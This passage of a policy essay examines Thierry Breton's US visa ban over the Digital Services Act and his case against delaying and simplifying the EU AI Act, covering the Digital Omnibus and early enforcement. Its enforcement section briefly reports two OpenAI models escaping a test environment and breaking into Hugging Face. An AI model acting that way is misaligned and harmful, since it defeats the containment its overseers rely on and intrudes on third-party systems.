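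In August 2025 he declined Jordan's invitation to testify before Congress, saying the Commission would answer directly, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

On 23 December 2025 the US State Department barred Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country. According to DW, the others were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German organisation HateAid. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, a database of US immigration measures, records that the department accused the five of organised efforts to "coerce American platforms to censor, demonetize, and suppress American viewpoints". The department used a provision that excludes foreigners whose entry could have serious consequences for US foreign policy, and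 that does not require the government to show that they broke any law.

Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, called Breton the "mastermind" of the DSA and cited his warning to Musk, according to the compliance firm Captain Compliance. A visa policy from May 2025 had already covered foreigners who demand that US platforms adopt global moderation rules or whose censorship "reaches beyond their authority and into the United States". The Immigration Policy Tracking Project also records this wording.

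Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's foreign minister, answered that the DSA has "absolutely no extraterritorial reach", as the ABA Journal reported. He is right about the law, which protects users in the EU. But it can also affect users elsewhere, because large platforms tend to have one set of rules for the whole world and may change it to satisfy Brussels. Breton's letter to Musk also made the law's territorial limit look weak, because EU users can see nearly everything Americans post on X and Breton had chosen an American election interview as his example. Washington can fairly complain about that letter, but it does not justify punishing a former official for a law that elected legislators passed. Breton had been out of office for fifteen months, so barring him could not change any pending case. The ban makes more sense as a warning to officials still in office, and Secretary of State Marco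 Rubio said that he was ready to add names.

Breton first replied by asking whether "McCarthy's witch hunt" was back. In a post quoted in Miller Mayer's *European Leaders Denounce U.S. Travel Sanctions Attributed to 'Censorship'*, he also said that 90% of the European Parliament and all 27 member states had voted for the DSA. Parliament voted 539 to 54 for the law, with 30 abstentions, so his percentage is about right without the abstentions. This support counters the suggestion that one commissioner was behind the law, though it does not prove that the law respects free speech.

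President Macron called the bans "intimidation and coercion", and the Commission asked Washington for clarification and promised to respond "swiftly and decisively" if needed (Fortune, 2025). But on the French channel TF1 on 28 December, Breton called the EU institutions "very weak, too weak" at a time when "predators" surrounded Europe, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former EU Official Hit With US Visa Ban Urges Bloc to Fight* (2025).

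Breton has explained the ban in several ways. At the April 2026 hearing he linked it to the American campaign to use tariffs to bargain over digital laws. Later in the hearing he noted that the ban came soon after the fine on X, but said he was not claiming that the fine caused it. He also said that a senior State Department official in the Biden administration had privately thanked him in August 2024 for his work on digital regulation, and he suspected that this had not helped him. Nobody else has confirmed that conversation. The fine can hardly be the whole explanation, because the visa policy and the committee's case against him both predate it by months.

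Ahmed, one of the five and a US permanent resident, sued, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him (Reuters, *US judge halts detention of anti-disinformation British campaigner*, 2025). Breton's best hope has been diplomacy. Macron asked Trump to lift the sanctions in February 2026 (torre.news, *Macron asks Trump to lift sanctions on EU officials*, 2026), but in March Rogers defended US policy before Congress as "taking the side of self-governance" (Jackson, *Charting the Transatlantic Far Right Campaign Against Europe's Digital Rules*, 2026). The sanctions were still in force in September, when the French MEP Christophe Grudler wrote to ask von der Leyen to intervene (La Lettre, *L'eurodéputé Christophe Grudler pointe l'immobilisme de von der Leyen face aux sanctions*, 2026).

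## Breton's case against delaying and simplifying the AI Act

While the US government was attacking the DSA in 2025, Europeans were debating whether to apply the rest of the AI Act on time. People often argued for or against a "pause" without saying which of four things they meant.

Pausing the whole Act would have suspended even the bans that already applied. Postponing some dates, known as stopping the clock, leaves the duties as they are but gives companies longer to meet them. Simplifying the Act permanently changes the duties, for example by narrowing the definition of a high-risk system. The Commission can also leave the text unchanged and not enforce it, which requires no vote. Someone could consistently support one of these and oppose the others, so it matters which of them Breton was attacking.

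### Who asked for what in 2025

Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that on 3 July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the high-risk rules and on the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to apply a month later. They also asked for simplification, complaining of "unclear, overlapping" regulation. The companies included Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour and TotalEnergies, according to ActuIA's *Stop the Clock*, and the Commission refused, saying the deadlines were legally binding. Six days later 43 associations, including the digital rights network EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC, asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*.

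In September, Mario Draghi proposed the narrower step of pausing the high-risk stage until the EU better understood its drawbacks. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had started much of the talk about simplification with his 2024 report on European competitiveness. Denmark, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2025, made simpler digital rules one of its priorities.

*EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Commission official Yvo Volman told MEPs on 22 September that there would be no overall moratorium. When asked whether this also excluded a partial delay, he did not say that it did, according to IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting*. So the Commission did not strictly break its word on 19 November, when it proposed to postpone the high-risk rules and lighten several duties in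 the AI part of its Digital Omnibus, a package amending several digital laws. It did not propose changing the start date of the rules for AI models.

### Breton's article and testimony

Breton (2025) published his case in the Guardian on 18 November, the day before the Commission presented the package. In *The world's digital empires are jostling for power*, he defends four laws together: the DSA, the Digital Markets Act, the Data Act (which governs the use of industrial data) and the AI Act. He writes that MEPs adopted them by an overwhelming majority and the member states unanimously. He argues that anyone who wants to profit from the European market must obey its rules, and that Europe should not be afraid of displeasing people.

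*Why break the most successful legal framework in the world?*, published in Solutions Magazine, gives a fuller version of the argument and draws on a speech Breton had given a week earlier. It includes an appeal not to dismantle the four laws "through so-called 'omnibus' laws or other measures" a few months after they took effect, on the pretext that they are too complex or "anti-innovation". The magazine prints this appeal without quotation marks, but it is written as an exhortation and comes directly before "Let's not be 'useful idiots'!", which the magazine does attribute to him.

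The magazine's article attributes the description of the omnibus as an "ideological rewrite" to "many observers", not to Breton. The attack on the plans for the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, is the magazine's own. Breton, by contrast, told the French parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 that an omnibus to simplify that law would be welcome, according to the Assemblée nationale record.

In these November statements, Breton opposed dismantling the laws but did not address postponement. He did not mention the Act's start dates, the two-year pause that the chief executives wanted or the standards that companies were waiting for. Anyone who cites the article as a case against delaying the Act is extending his argument, although Breton would probably not object.

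In his April testimony, four months after the US visa ban, Breton was asked whether the omnibus was a retreat. He answered that he had never seen lawmakers reopen texts so soon, after three or four years of parliamentary work and before anyone could measure the effects. Companies, he said, had already changed their practices to comply. He described the laws as a framework into which legislators could "plug" new rules for particular sectors without altering the structure. He said the AI Act applied in stages until 2030, so the attempt to change it was more ideological than functional.

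He also told the deputies that "every delay opens a breach". He was talking about slow enforcement of laws that already applied, mainly the DSA, not about delaying the AI Act.

Breton's testimony also shows that he accepts simplification in some cases. He wanted simpler factory permits because Europe had been adding paperwork for thirty years and had the experience to judge it. He seems to accept simplifying a law once it has been in force long enough for people to know what is wrong with it.

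### A large majority for a young law

Breton told the inquiry that between 85% and 95% of MEPs had voted for each of the digital laws. This is about right for the AI Act, which Parliament adopted in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. That is 85% of those taking part, or 92% without the abstentions. The ambassadors of the 27 member states had unanimously endorsed the text the month before.

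Breton asked the deputies whether 90% of MEPs could have been so wrong, but this is a weak argument against changing the law, because a supporter of the delay could now ask the same question about the votes on the omnibus. In March 2026, the month before he testified, Parliament adopted its position in favour of postponing the high-risk rules by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. That was a larger majority than the Act itself had received. The final text had less support but still passed easily, with 423 votes for, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

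Breton's argument that the law had barely begun to apply was stronger. When he wrote in November 2025, the main high-risk rules did not yet apply, so nobody could have measured their effect on European companies. This is a good reply to Draghi in particular, because pausing a rule that has never applied is a poor way to discover its drawbacks. One can learn something from companies' preparations, but not whether the rule prevents harm.

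The same fact is a much weaker argument against people who complained that the EU had not finished preparing the rules, because they could see that documents were missing without waiting for results.

### Where the pressure came from

In the magazine's version of Breton's argument, the transatlantic origin of the attacks is "clear to everyone". By April he was more careful. He mentioned journalists who wondered whether the omnibus was a concession, but declined to judge whether they were right.

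The United States did put pressure on EU digital law, including through the tariff threats of August 2025. *EU digital policy in 2025* (2026), from FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, calls the omnibus a direct response to both the Draghi report and the new US administration. But the Draghi report came from Europe, and for the AI Act the European pressure looks stronger than the American. The chief executives who wrote in July ran European companies, and Mistral, which had lobbied for softer model rules in 2023, also signed their letter. On the day Breton's article appeared, France and Germany used the Berlin digital summit he mentions in its opening lines to call for a twelve-month postponement of the high-risk rules.

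Some critics think the law itself is bad, and calling them useful idiots does not answer their objections. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), for example, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems.

The choice of what to delay also fits an internal explanation better. The EU kept the rules on general-purpose models on schedule, though they fall most heavily on American companies. It postponed the high-risk rules, which affect European banks, employers and manufacturers as well as foreign suppliers. If the main aim had been to please Washington, the EU would more likely have delayed the rules on general-purpose models. American companies also gained from the postponement, since they sell high-risk systems too, but that does not show that the EU postponed the rules for their benefit.

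Breton's remaining premise, that access to the market should depend on obeying the law, is hardly controversial. He asked whether the United States or China would decline to apply their own laws to please Europeans, and obviously they would not. But this only supports enforcing whatever law is in force. It has no bearing on what the law should require or when it should start, since a company that meets a postponed deadline is also obeying the law.

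### The missing standards

Supporters of the delay said that companies could not reliably comply with the high-risk rules before technical standards existed, which was a better argument than those about cost or competition.

The Act requires software for sorting CVs to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but it does not specify which errors to count, how to compare the results for men and women, or how accurate the software must be. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to turn such requirements into procedures that an engineer can follow. A company that follows an officially recognised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume it meets the corresponding requirement. Without a standard, the company has to devise its own tests and may learn only after the product launch that the regulator wanted different ones. The standards were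 due in 2025 but were not ready in time.

Some AI systems, including certain biometric systems and AI inside products such as medical devices, also need approval from an independent body. National authorities have to accredit these bodies first. Euronews (2025) quoted Hanane Taidi, head of the assessment companies' association TIC Council, as saying that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming those authorities. The approval system could not fully function until they named them, she said.

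The European Parliament and the Council eventually adopted this reasoning. In the recitals, or stated reasons, of their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they say compliance became more expensive than expected because standards, guidance and national authorities were late. In a report, the French Sénat also attributes the delay to the missing standards and calls it a sign of relative failure in EU decision-making.

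Breton did not answer this in his article or his testimony. He came closest when he said that companies had already adapted, but they can hardly have adapted to requirements whose details nobody had settled. Bruegel's *The European Commission’s Digital Omnibus could increase risks, not growth* (2025) argued, a few days before the package appeared, that the changes under discussion would endanger fundamental rights without making Europe more competitive. That is a serious objection to weaker duties, but it does not help a company that has no standard to follow.

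Opponents of delay can reply that standards are voluntary, and that the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies are late. They can also reply that the EU caused the problem, and that solving it by delay harms people who apply for jobs or loans. Regulators could also have started on time and been lenient with companies that made an honest attempt to comply. But a company cannot plan around a promise of leniency, especially when 27 countries have their own authorities and injured customers may sue. On balance, the case for postponing the high-risk rules was good, and Breton's arguments do not really answer it. However, it justifies only the later dates, not the permanent changes that came with them.

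### What the omnibus changed

The Council gave the amending law its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
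| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The dates for the earlier bans and the rules on general-purpose models did not change. The National Law Review warned companies not to see the law as a broad pause.

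The law also simplifies the rules. Companies now have to support their staff in learning about AI, where previously they had to ensure that staff knew enough about it. A component no longer counts as having a safety function if its only purpose is convenience or better performance, so fewer systems will be high-risk. AI in machinery moves to the separate law on machines, and the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements there by August 2028.

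Breton's warning fits the Commission's proposal better than the law that resulted. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have replaced companies' duty to train staff with encouragement from public authorities, and ended the registration of systems that fall under a high-risk heading but that their provider considers harmless. Parliament and the Council kept both duties in a lighter form. The proposal would also have made the start of the high-risk rules depend on the Commission finding that standards and guidance were ready, with the dates now in the law as the latest possible ones, but MEPs insisted on fixed dates.

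The changes strengthened the Act in some respects, so "dismantling" is the wrong word for them. The new ban is an example of the plugging-in that Breton recommended. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, gained sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms. It can inspect premises and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels mainly bought itself time. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry complained the wider deregulation drive was too slow, while digital rights groups complained that it went too far.

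Breton did not mention one lasting drawback of the delay. The high-risk rules do not cover a system that was already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. Under the original timetable, a recruitment tool launched in early 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. Now its maker can keep selling it unchanged after December 2027 without ever meeting the requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. The delay therefore exempts sixteen months' worth of new products, some of them for a long time, and gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027. This seems a stronger objection to the delay than any in his article.

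### Enforcing the model rules since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Breton had 169 people working on platforms in 2024.

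The rules faced a difficult case almost immediately. In July OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Benifei, Parliament's former co-rapporteur, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

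The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Euronews was still covering incidents at AI laboratories in mid-October, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

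These early steps were roughly what Breton asked for when he urged Europe to apply its laws swiftly, though a spokesman's warning does not commit anyone to act. They also concerned American companies at a time when Washington was hostile to EU digital regulation. By the autumn of 2026, the retreat Breton feared had not happened on the part of the Act he had fought hardest to make binding.

Enforcement of the high-risk rules is more doubtful, because national authorities will do much of it. According to the Yicai article, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, which authority would be the contact point for supervision. The standards and the authorities now have to be ready by December 2027. If they are late again, companies could repeat the argument that won them the first postponement.
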